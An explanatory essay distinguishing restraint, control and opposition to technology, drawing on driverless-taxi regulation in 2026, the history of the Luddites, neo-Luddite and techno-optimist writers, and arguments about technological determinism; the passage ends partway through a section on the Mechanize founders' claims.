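# Human control over transformative technology, and what it means to be against technology

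## What do people mean by restraining, controlling and opposing a technology?

Human control over technology, a subject in philosophy, history, law and engineering, concerns whether people can decide which technologies come into use, make them work as intended, and correct or stop them when they don't. In debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), people often treat three positions as one: holding a technology back, keeping control of it, and opposing technology in general. A person can take any one of these positions without the other two.

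The debate is mostly about transformative technologies, meaning those whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied that comparison to AI in 2016. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared his definition with three others and found all four somewhat ambiguous, because they left unclear what a change on that scale would consist of. They propose that the core of the idea is "practically irreversible change", which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources. Electricity qualifies, since removing it now would very likely kill people on a catastrophic scale. So do nuclear weapons, although they transformed war and diplomacy rather than the whole economy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place the agricultural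 and industrial revolutions at a higher level of transformation than either.

Restraint is a decision to delay, limit or forgo developing or deploying a particular technology. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay on technologies that states and firms chose not to build, Matthijs Maas reserves the word for decisions to withhold a technology indefinitely and treats delay as milder. The wider sense is more practical, because a delay with no end date looks the same as an indefinite ban while it lasts. In either sense, restraint applies to particular technologies. The computer scientist Bill Joy, whom Maas quotes, called in 2000 for "relinquishment", by which he meant limiting only "the technologies that are too dangerous".

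Control is the ability to make a technology do what one chooses, and to correct or stop it when it does not. Opposition to technology in general is the view that technological development as a whole is harmful and ought to be stopped or reversed. People use the insult "Luddite", after the English machine-breakers of 1811–1817, to attribute this view to many who may not hold it. Restraint and control are possible only if human choice can change the course of technology, which technological determinists doubt.

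### A town and its driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are not transformative in the sense above, but city councils and regulators argued about them in public throughout 2026, and the arguments are easy to follow. Suppose a company asks to run them in a town. The council restrains the technology if it caps the fleet at fifty cars or delays the first licence for a year. It controls the technology if it admits any number of cars but requires a remote stop, holds the company liable for crashes, and keeps the power to withdraw the permit. Residents oppose technology, or come close to it, if they reject the taxis along with self-service tills and automatic ticket gates because they want no further automation of any kind. A resident who dislikes all automation but would welcome a new vaccine is still not against technology in general.

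California has combined a wider rollout with closer control. In April 2026 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lifted its ban on heavy driverless lorries. The same rules, summarised in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), allow local emergency officials to declare an area off limits. A company then has two minutes to direct its vehicles out. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. The rules restrain the rollout somewhat too, by requiring a company to complete 50,000 miles of testing, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, in each phase before moving to the next.

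A government can ban a technology without being able to control it. Colorado's legislature took all regulation of automated driving away from cities in 2017, as Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars* reported in autumn 2026. If Denver's council banned the cars tomorrow, it would have no lawful way to enforce the ban. Other bans are hard to enforce because breaches are harder to see than a driverless taxi on the street. Maas lists monitoring and enforcement among the reasons many people doubt that states could jointly hold AI back.

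The wording of a rule does not always show whether it would control a technology or ban it. On 1 October 2026 the Minneapolis council voted 7–6 to require a licensed person in every driverless taxi, within reach of the steering and brakes and paid at least the minimum wage, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*. As worded, this is a demand for control, since the person could take over. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, called it a "de-facto ban". Mayor Jacob Frey called it a "backdoor ban" and vetoed it, and the veto stood. They had a point about the effect, at least, because the requirement would undo the savings from running without a driver, as noted in Mass Transit's *MN*, a news report on Minneapolis and St. Paul.

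Restraint can also serve control. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described what others now call the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, a society could still change its course, but knows too little about the harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Societies know too little early on because, as the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build their lives around it.

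Collingridge's solution was to keep decisions easy to correct. He used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken. When nobody can know the control cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, and he wanted societies to keep several technical options open so that they did not depend on one. For example, a town can keep its power to withdraw taxi permits usable by capping them early. If it admits only fifty taxis and keeps its buses, withdrawing the permits means some longer waits. If thousands of taxis have replaced the buses and the bus drivers have found other work, the council still has the same legal power, but using it would strand much of the town.

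St. Paul, next door to Minneapolis, is trying something like this. Its council voted 7–0 on 14 October to commission a study and to set standards "before fully automated vehicle companies begin commercial operation in the city". Acting early has the weakness Collingridge named, since St. Paul will be writing rules for a service it has never had. It can at least learn from the 15 or more metropolitan areas where driverless taxis already run, which the first place to adopt a technology cannot do.

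### Three levels of control

Whether a technology is under control depends on whose control one means. The person using a system has operational control, the body that builds or deploys it has organisational control, and the public has societal control through its institutions. For a driverless taxi, the passenger or a remote operator has operational control, the company has organisational control, and a council or state regulator exercises societal control.

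On 31 March 2026, about a hundred driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the streets of Wuhan. The technology column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网, 2026) attributes this to a lost connection to the company's cloud platform, since the cars were programmed to halt where they were if they lost the link. Local police spoke only of a probable systems fault, so the column's explanation may be incomplete or wrong. Some passengers were stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. According to the column, they couldn't get effective help through the emergency button or the phone in the rear-seat screen, and traffic police had to get them out.

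If it is right, though, every car stopped as it was designed to, but nobody was in control. A passenger who cannot make a car pull over or start again has no operational control, and a company that has lost contact with its fleet has no organisational control until contact is restored. Societal control held, because the authorities suspended the Wuhan service and stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) also reported the freeze, and compared the failure to a less dramatic one among Waymo's cars in San Francisco the previous December.

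Denver lacked societal control over Waymo's driverless cars, though the company mostly had their operation under control. Waymo had 60 cars there, across 50 square miles. A police lieutenant told the council that the cars had been in four minor crashes and at fault in none. Four crashes are too few to prove much, and the cars had also driven into a farmers' market and onto wet asphalt, but the company had since made an adjustment for road closures. The city could not issue, influence or revoke Waymo's permit, or require the company to share data. The permit came from a state commission, which had no application form for driverless vehicles and so classed them as "luxury limousines". Waymo certified its own safety by ticking a box. Colorado's public therefore had formal control at state level but none at city level.

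Societal control also depends on companies for information, and a regulator with full legal powers can still act on a false picture if that information is misleading. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in California knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company. The Cruise car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. According to the same paper, the DMV knew about stalled cars only from social media and news reports, and companies must now report these stoppages.

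### Control, its use, and influence

Control is an ability, so someone can have it without using it. Until April 2026, the DMV could penalize a company that broke its rules only by suspending or revoking its permit, and it used these penalties sparingly. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023 and one collided with a fire engine, the department instead worked out an agreement in which the company voluntarily halved its fleet. Cruise presumably agreed because the department could have taken every car off the road, so that power had an effect without being used. Still, a regulator has less control than its legal powers imply if its penalties are so drastic that it is reluctant to use them. The DMV can now reduce a company's fleet, hours or area, and lift the restriction when the company shows that it has fixed the fault.

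The Chinese authorities had again authorised driverless taxis by late July 2026, after suspending them for several months, according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. Although this ended the restraint, the authorities still have control because they can freeze licences again.

Influence is weaker than either, because someone with influence can make an outcome more likely but cannot settle it. In September 2026, San Diego's council voted unanimously to urge the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, as Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026) reported. The council had no power to make that change itself. San Francisco's transport authority had asked the state in January 2023 to refuse Waymo's request for commercial service across the city, citing emergency calls about cars that blocked traffic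 for minutes to hours. By September 2025, Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California.

Small fines belong here too, because even if they work, the company is still choosing to comply. Police in California can now cite a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the vehicle-safety specialist Philip Koopman told ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a ticket for several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company". He said keeping score might be enough to make a company behave.

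Even someone who can stop a machine may not control it. In 2023 activists immobilised driverless cars in California by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They could stop a car, but they couldn't direct it or change what they disliked about it. Philosophers who write about "meaningful" human control require more. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its actions must be traceable to a person who understands both the system and their own responsibility.

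### Three questions for any position

The labels people give their own positions and their opponents' are a poor guide to what those positions are. It helps to ask how much technology a person objects to, on what grounds, and what evidence would change their mind.

Coverage of Waymo shows that people can want to restrain a technology without opposing technology in general. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes the company's exclusion from New York to the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions, while it was operating in ten other American cities. The dispute concerned one service in one place. In Denver, an organiser for a drivers' group said it wanted a strong regulatory framework or a complete ban, so it would accept either control or restraint. The group represents rideshare drivers, who get their work through a phone app, and it would be odd to call them enemies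 of technology. Yet a St. Paul resident treated the argument about one service as an argument about progress, writing to his council that keeping Waymo out would repeat the error of "protecting buggy-whip work" after the car arrived.

The same restriction can be a response to different objections. Chinese regulators froze approvals for driverless taxis in late 2024 to calm people in Wuhan who feared for taxi drivers' jobs. They froze approvals again in 2026 because the cars had failed. Making the cars handle a lost connection safely would address the second concern but not the first. It might even make the first worse, since more reliable driverless taxis would displace more drivers.

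Asking what evidence would change someone's mind often reveals more about their position than the reason they give. Robin Wonsley, who backed the Minneapolis ordinance, said it was also meant to protect workers, so a spotless crash record would probably not satisfy her, but secure work for drivers might. St. Paul's council is waiting for a study before it decides, so its position is more or less deliberately open. Some people object on principle and could name no evidence that would change their minds. That isn't irrational, but more safety data will not settle the argument with them.

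Maas's essay in Verfassungsblog shows how the questions apply to AI. He asks whether the world should slow or halt AI until there is "overwhelming evidence" that someone can align it (make it act in accordance with human values) and keep it under control. The restraint he considers would apply to one technology, because of its danger, and would end once that evidence existed. He adds that long-termists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, have generally thought that people should build advanced AI eventually. He would consider permanently giving up some forms of it if safe alignment looked astronomically unlikely.

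For AI in late 2026, the practical risk is that people mistake a response to one demand for a response to another. A pause improves people's ability to correct or stop a system only if someone uses the time to build that ability. Requiring an off switch or an outside auditor doesn't necessarily slow development. Asking for any of these measures doesn't imply a view about technology in general.

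## Who is "anti-technology"?

The original Luddites were textile workers in the Midlands and North of England whose aims were narrower than people now imply when they use "Luddite" as an insult. A few later writers came much closer to opposing technology in general and explained why at length.

### What the Luddites demanded and what they broke

The Luddite movement began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on frames, machines their trade had used for about two hundred years. According to *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004), they had two main grievances. Their employers, the hosiers, used wide frames to make cheap material, then cut and sewed it into shoddy stockings instead of having each stocking knitted in one piece. The hosiers also hired "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required.

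In February 1811 the knitters removed the jack-wires from frames, which stopped the machines without wrecking them, and left the wires in local churches as "hostages" for the hosiers' good behaviour, as Griffin recounts in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. The hosiers did not give way, and on 11 March knitters smashed about 60 frames in the village of Arnold. In November a group forced its way into a hosier's house in Bulwell and destroyed every wide frame but left the standard frames alone. Luddites later broke some standard frames too, where the owners paid reduced rates or had women working them. The men were partly defending their own place in the trade against cheaper workers, including women, a motive their modern admirers tend to leave out.

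In Yorkshire, the dispute was more directly about machines. Croppers finished woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, and the new shearing frame let workers do the same job with much less skill. The gig mill, which also threatened the croppers, had been illegal since the reign of Edward VI. Around Manchester, the targets included steam-powered looms, which employers were using to lower skilled weavers' wages.

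Nottingham officials and hosiers responded to the frame-breaking by offering £2,000 for informers, and Parliament raised the maximum penalty from fourteen years' transportation to death. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, put the number of troops sent against the Luddites at 12,000, far more than Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808. In Yorkshire, two Luddites died attacking a guarded mill at Rawfolds in April 1812, and others murdered the mill owner William Horsfall. The authorities executed George Mellor and several more Luddites the following January.

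Binfield thinks how the Luddite movement ended shows that machinery was not its main cause. The machines stayed, but the government lifted wartime trade restrictions, food prices eased, and some employers made concessions on wages and on how they used the machines. This evidence is suggestive, but the government also used spies and troops against the Luddites, and that repression could have ended a purely anti-machine movement too.

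Hobsbawm gave the best-known account of why people broke machines, calling it "collective bargaining by riot". Most hosiers owned the frames and rented them to knitters scattered across villages and cottages, where a strike was hard to enforce. Nobody could use a broken frame to undercut the strikers, and the owner bore the loss. On this account, the Midlands Luddites attacked frames for the same reason other workers burned an employer's hayricks. Hobsbawm said their attacks weren't directed against new machinery at all. Griffin describes the wide frames as new, but agrees that most early attacks were about wages and conditions.

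In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson placed the Luddites in a larger political change, in which Parliament was dropping old laws that protected skilled trades. It repealed the apprenticeship rules for wool in 1809. Thompson wanted to rescue the croppers and stockingers from "the enormous condescension of posterity" (quoted in Palmer 1994, *Homage to Edward Thompson, Part II*). The journalist Brian Merchant, who calls himself a Luddite, makes a similar case. He told NPR in June 2026 that the workers hated "not the machinery itself, but the way the machinery was being used" (*Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today*).

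Merchant's reading suits Nottingham better than Yorkshire. A Nottingham knitter could keep his standard frame and object to what the hosier did with a wide one. A Yorkshire cropper facing a machine that did his whole job had less reason to separate the machine from its use. It is fair to say that the Luddites were not against technology, since they objected to a handful of machines and earned their living with tools and machines of their own, but it goes too far to say that they objected only to how those few machines were used.

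### How the name became an insult

Merchant traces the use of "Luddite" as an insult to the trials, where prosecutors presented the Luddites as misguided vandals, and to businesses that later found the comparison useful. According to Christianity Today's *Questioning Progress*, the word stayed on the fringes of common usage for 180 years as a name for an irrational and violent fear of machines.

Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd* observes that "Luddite" now covers anything from not being able to unmute oneself on a video call to unthinking opposition to every change. This range makes it an effective insult, because someone who objects to facial recognition can be accused of incompetence or fear. Binfield would like everyone to stop using the word outside its historical setting, including people who have adopted it proudly.

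### Opposition to technology in general

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. The *Washington Post* published his essay *Industrial Society and Its Future* in September 1995, after he had promised to stop the bombings if a major newspaper printed it. He argued that people need to set themselves serious goals and reach them by their own efforts, and that industrial society denies them this because it must regulate behaviour closely to function. He wanted a revolution to bring down the industrial system, and he accepted that its collapse would cause great suffering.

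Even Kaczynski did not object to every tool. He distinguished small-scale technology, which a small community can make and maintain by itself, from technology that depends on large-scale organisation. A refrigerator, for example, needs factory-made parts and a power supply. He opposed only the second kind, though that includes nearly everything invented since the industrial revolution.

His case for revolution depends on the claim that modern technology is a single system, so that nobody can keep advanced medicine and discard the rest. If a society can give up one technology and keep related ones, reform is possible and the case for revolution loses its main support. Whether societies can do this is a historical question, which the essay's general remarks about technology do not answer.

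In *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990), the psychologist Chellis Glendinning wrote that "Neo-Luddites are not anti-technology". She reasoned that technology is part of human creativity and culture. She then called for people to dismantle six kinds of technology: nuclear, chemical, genetic engineering, television, electromagnetic and computer. She wanted to replace them with community-owned solar, wind and water power, farming and medicine modelled on natural systems, methods of resolving conflict, and tools simple enough for their users to understand.

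Her disclaimer is hard to reconcile with her list. Taken literally, the list would eliminate most medicines, radio and probably the electricity grid, and it isn't clear how a village would run a wind turbine without electromagnetic technology. Still, she sorted technologies by what she thought they did to people, and she wanted new ones invented. She opposed most modern technology, which in practice puts her near Kaczynski, but she did not think that technological development had to be harmful.

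Glendinning's followers were milder in person than in writing. In April 1996 some of them met in Barnesville, Ohio, for what they called the Second Luddite Congress and adopted a manifesto of "passive resistance" to consumerism and computer-age technology, according to the encyclopedia article *Neo-Luddism*. One man stood up and confessed to being "one of the enemy" because he worked for an engineering firm, but Christianity Today reported that nobody treated him as an enemy.

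Roszak, in *In Defense of the Living Earth*, claimed that no movement has ever called all technology evil, and that people who favour unlimited industrial growth would have to invent such opponents if they didn't exist. He appears to be right about movements, but at least one person, Kaczynski, wanted to reverse technological development as a whole, making an exception only for hand tools.

### The 2015 Luddite Award

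In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, announced ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award. ITIF (2015) said that neo-Luddites want a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change". The nominees included states that had banned red-light cameras, the paper industry for opposing electronic labels, campaigners against "killer robots", and "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse. This last group won in January 2016 with 27% of a public vote.

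Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015) quotes ITIF's working definition of a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". This definition describes restraint, and would include anyone who has ever wanted to delay a single product. Hardly anyone on the list fits the description of people who want a world without innovation. The paper industry, for example, was presumably protecting its sales.

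ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, partly conceded the point when he announced the result. In ITIF (2016) he said that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were "of course" not Luddites, but had given "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse by frightening the public. He worried that fear would cut funding for AI research. A year before it grouped Musk with the Luddites, ITIF had given its main award to states that stopped his company, Tesla, from selling cars directly to customers, as ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* pointed out.

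Two AI researchers had already replied to the nominations on Christmas Eve. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Max Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works on extreme risks from technology. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) wrote that if Alan Turing, Bill Gates and Musk were Luddites, "the word has lost its meaning". This is one of their weaker arguments, since a famous inventor can still be wrong about the next invention, or hostile to it. Their stronger argument was that they wanted research to keep AI beneficial so that AI research could continue. They also noted that investment in AI had reached record levels while the supposed alarmists were speaking.

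Even then they favoured one restraint, a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. They compared themselves to the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons, after which both sciences continued to flourish. In March 2023 FLI went further with an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. ITIF's definition now made the signatories Luddites, although the request still concerned only one technology and had a time limit.

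### Is "technology" one thing?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, like Kaczynski, judged technology as a whole, but he took the opposite extreme. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, he argued that more technology can solve any material problem, including those caused by technology. He listed existential risk, tech ethics and the precautionary principle among the ideas he considered enemies, and argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented.

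Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, had argued in July of that year that this is a mistake in either direction. Technologies have little in common beyond being applications of knowledge that tend to increase what people can do. A computer virus and a glucose monitor are both technologies, but knowing this doesn't help anyone decide which to welcome. She accepted that technology's benefits had outweighed its harms so far, but she objected to forecasting from that record, especially when enthusiasts leave nuclear and chemical weapons out of it. AI might resemble a weapon or a new kind of mind as much as it resembles a plough. She recommended comparing it with smaller groups of more similar cases, such as other machine-learning systems, and thinking directly about what a more intelligent system could do.

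A critic replied that "technological progress is good" works well as a default, just as "lying is bad" does. Some lies are justified, but the rule is usually right, and it prompts people to look for strong evidence before making an exception. He added that many people are biased against whatever is new but happily use what was new ten years ago. Another critic argued that narrower groups contain fewer cases, so anyone who picks one in advance is partly choosing the answer. For example, someone who groups AI with weapons will expect much worse outcomes than someone who groups it with office software.

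The second objection does count against Elmore's method, and her use of different comparisons for different questions only partly answers it. But the default has problems too. Its good record comes from technologies that people regulated, redesigned or abandoned when they went wrong, so it cannot show that a technology will do well if everyone leaves it alone. The default is also a claim about what usually happens, and a decision has to take account of how bad the unusual case would be. A hypothetical technology with a 90% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 10% chance of doing 20 units of harm will probably turn out well, but its expected result is a loss of 1.1 units. The first critic saw this, and said that he too thought the risk of extinction from AI was far too high and supported careful regulation.

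The disagreement is therefore mostly about which default to start from, and how much this matters depends on when the evidence arrives. If it arrives too late for people to act on it easily, as in Collingridge's dilemma, a default that evidence can override offers little protection.

William Cobbett, the leading English radical of the Luddites' time, is an example of someone overriding the default. In 1816 he published a letter telling the Luddites that there could be no solid objection to machinery, because employers would spend the wages they saved on other work. Griffin relates that by 1831 Cobbett had decided that threshing machines did not pay, and that it was better for farm labourers to thresh by hand than to do useless work while half-fed. He may have been wrong about threshing, but he changed his mind about one machine by looking at its effects in the villages that used it.

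### The label in 2026

NPR reported that David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, recently called the prediction that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day". The prediction may well be wrong, but it is a forecast about employment, and someone could believe it while welcoming the job losses or building the AI.

An April opinion article on the Greek news site Skai.gr uses the name "Luddite" more carefully, but still in two ways. It argues that the original Luddites do not deserve their reputation, because the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had made it illegal for workers to bargain collectively over wages, whereas Americans have courts and legislatures. It then urges the United States to resist "Luddite tendencies", and gives as an example a Tennessee bill that would have punished creating a companion chatbot with at least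 15 years in prison. But a legislator proposed that bill, working through the kind of institution that the article says the Luddites lacked.

Others want to reclaim the name "Luddite". Brookings' commentary *We should all be Luddites* (2025) argues that the Luddites' real concern was "who controlled the terms of technological change". It calls for control through clear rules on when employers may monitor workers and when AI may replace human decision-makers. In Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, human rights advocates cite Glendinning's manifesto and call their own approach neo-Luddite. They seek restraint through outright bans on some uses of AI, such as facial recognition, but do not take up her proposal to dismantle computers. Students in campus "Luddite clubs" mostly want to get off their smartphones.

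Other people refuse to use AI. Jim Lee, the president of DC Comics, told New York Comic Con in 2025 that the company would not support AI-generated stories or art, "not now, not ever", as long as he and his colleague Anne DePies were in charge. Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu criticise abstention in Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer*. They compare it with abstinence-only sex education, which has failed to reduce teenage pregnancy, and worry that communities that avoid AI will be the least able to question or benefit from it.

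Their comparison works as an argument against a campaign to make everyone abstain, but it applies much less to Lee, who made a rule for his own company's comics. They also describe the "AI Luddites" inconsistently, first as "not so much anti-tech as pro-human" and, a few paragraphs later, as part of "a growing anti-tech movement".

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that early on 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to a gate and hurt nobody. The man then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*. Police arrested him there, and he faces federal charges as well as state charges that include attempted murder. On 8 July, a judge set a date for the preliminary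 hearing and new details emerged about the man's mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

According to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*, the federal complaint describes a document the man was carrying that opposed AI, named company executives and referred to "our impending extinction". The published excerpts concern AI and the people who build it, with no objection to technology in general. In a blog post after the attack, Altman wrote that he could "empathize with anti-technology sentiments" and that much criticism of his industry came from sincere concern. His response was generous, but it used "anti-technology" for what looks like a much narrower opposition to AI.

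Many people who reject violence also fear extinction. SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026) reports that PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, told the authorities the man was not a member, though he had posted on its online forum two years earlier. PauseAI and FLI condemned the attack. If he did it, he is responsible, and his guilt would have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Whether talk of extinction makes violence more likely is a reasonable question, but one case cannot answer it.

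How much technology people oppose is also a poor predictor of whether they will use violence. Kaczynski opposed nearly all modern technology and murdered people, but the delegates in Ohio, who objected to much of it, chose passive resistance. The Yorkshire Luddites objected to a few machines, and some of them killed a man.

### Asking each of them the three questions

The table shows how much technology people object to, on what grounds, and what might change their minds. The last column is partly guesswork, because few of them said what would. The table leaves out the man accused of the San Francisco attack, whose views no court has yet examined.

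| Who | What they object to | Grounds | What might change their minds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Midlands knitters | Wide frames, and frames worked below the customary rate | Wages, quality, apprenticeship | Better pay and enforced trade rules |
| Yorkshire croppers | Shearing frames and gig mills | Loss of their craft | Secure work, perhaps |
| Kaczynski | All technology that needs large-scale organisation | Freedom and purpose | In theory, proof that societies can keep some modern technologies and drop others |
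| Glendinning | Six broad families of technology | Health, nature, concentrated power | Safety data would answer only some of her objections |
| Russell and Tegmark in 2015 | Offensive autonomous weapons | Loss of human control | Reliable human control, perhaps |
| Elmore | Advanced AI, for now | Risk of catastrophe | Strong evidence of safety |
| Merchant | Technology that employers use to exploit people | Work and power | A real say for those affected |
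| Lee | AI-generated comics | What counts as art | Probably nothing |
| Atkinson | Warnings about AI, rather than a technology | Productivity and funding | Perhaps evidence that warnings do not reduce investment |
| Andreessen | Restraint, rather than any technology | Growth and lives saved | He named nothing |

There is some evidence of what the knitters would accept. On 26 March 1811, two weeks after the first attack at Arnold, a public meeting condemned the frame-breaking but resolved to restore piece rates to their earlier level. Griffin says this pacified the knitters for a while, although frame-breaking occurred at Mansfield three days later and in two other places in April. Power presses, which arrived after 1815, left printers no worse off, and Hobsbawm found little sign that anyone resisted them.

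## Can anyone steer the course of technology?

The knitters and croppers assumed that people could decide which machines their trades used. Technological determinists doubt this, because they think technology develops by its own logic and human choice does little to change its course. If they are right, restraint is futile and public control of technology is mostly for show. But there are several arguments for determinism, and some leave much more room for choice than others.

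### Three arguments that nobody steers

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, in *The Technological Society*, which appeared in French in 1954, wrote about what he called technique. He meant far more than machines. P2P Foundation's *Technological Society* quotes his definition, "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity, so technique includes advertising and personnel management as well as assembly lines. His argument runs roughly as follows:

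1. In every field, people compare methods by their efficiency and adopt the most efficient one almost automatically.
2. Each new technique creates problems that only further techniques can solve.
3. Techniques depend on one another, so nobody can accept or reject one in isolation.
4. Therefore technique grows by its own logic, and choices about particular technologies hardly affect it.

In EBSCO's summary of this view, people can neither ignore technique nor reverse it. Kaczynski admired Ellul's book, and his claim that modern technology is a single system closely resembles Ellul's third step. According to *Ellul and Technique*, Ellul thought that learning to use one technique well achieves little, but that people could still find a way out by changing their values as a whole.

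*The Sociology of Technique*, a chapter on Ellul, describes technique as the most efficient way to reach an organisation's goals. The trouble is that a method that is efficient for one goal can be poor for another. Wide frames were efficient at making cheap material but bad at making stockings that lasted, and the hosiers decided which goal counted. Ellul could reply that modern societies nearly always choose cheapness and output. That may be true, but he would still need to explain why.

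The American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, took a more concrete route:

1. A large technical system works only if its surroundings suit it. An electricity grid needs fuel, engineers, land for its cables and customers with fairly predictable habits.
2. Once people depend on the system, they supply whatever it needs, and the organisations that run it adjust their own aims to fit. Winner called this "reverse adaptation".
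3. Therefore people adapt to their technology more than they direct it.

Winner thought that people had stopped deliberating about machines, not that machines had wills of their own. One of his suggestions, which he called "epistemological Luddism", was to disconnect some systems for a while to find out how much people had come to depend on them. This would be pointless if nobody could ever steer technology.

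The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, made a claim about the very long run, the "technological completion conjecture". It states that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". His reasoning has two premises:

1. Scientific and technological work continues on a broad front.
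2. As it continues, instruments and general knowledge improve, until a route that everyone had neglected becomes easy or a different route to the same capability opens up.
3. Therefore someone eventually obtains the capability, whatever earlier researchers chose to work on.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even after unlimited effort. Or people might be able to develop the only technology that provides a capability but never do so, even though science continues. The second is what permanently successful restraint would look like, so the conjecture assumes that restraint eventually fails without showing that it must.

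The conjecture also has no deadline, so a ban that held for three hundred years would not refute it, even though almost everyone now alive would call that ban a success. It does not imply that people will use a capability once they have it. Bostrom adds that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and culture, and on chance. He allows that a rerun of history might have had no industrial revolution, only a slow trickle of inventions.

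### How competition narrows the choice

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism, military–economic adaptationism, that would explain why efficient methods tend to win, at least in some circumstances. Some technologies make the states, firms or other groups that adopt them richer or better armed. A group that declines such a technology loses customers or territory to rivals that use it, or copies them in order to survive. Each group is free to refuse, but those that keep refusing dwindle, so eventually most of the remaining groups use the technology, including some that never wanted it.

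How quickly this happens depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose two countries have equal economies growing at 2% a year, and one adopts a technology that raises its growth to 3%. Its economy will take about 71 years to become twice as large as the other's, so the country that declined the technology has decades to reconsider. If the technology raised growth to 12%, the same gap would open in a little over seven years.

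The mechanism applies only under what Dafoe called scope conditions. Competition must be strong, and the technology must make a real difference to who wins. The most prominent condition is the scale of analysis. Across whole civilisations and several centuries, this kind of selection can outweigh individual decisions, but someone who studies one firm for five years will find arguments, accidents and choices. Determinists and their critics can therefore both be right about the same technology when they study it at different scales.

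The argument implies two further limits. First, the pressure to adopt a technology eases if rivals can agree to refrain and can check that the others are doing so, because then nobody gains by adopting alone. Second, competition constrains only the choices that affect how well rivals compete. A country may need electricity to keep up with its neighbours, but it can probably keep up whether a city council or a private company owns the power stations.

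### "The future of AI is already written"

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, apply an argument of this type to AI. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put up barriers that delay the water, but it still reaches the valley floor. They argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses now.

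Much of their evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. In a more recent case, the founders estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and GPT-4's training followed two years later. Kelly (2010) had already argued that if such coincidences mean technology converges as biological evolution does, a replay of history would produce much the same inventions in much the same order.

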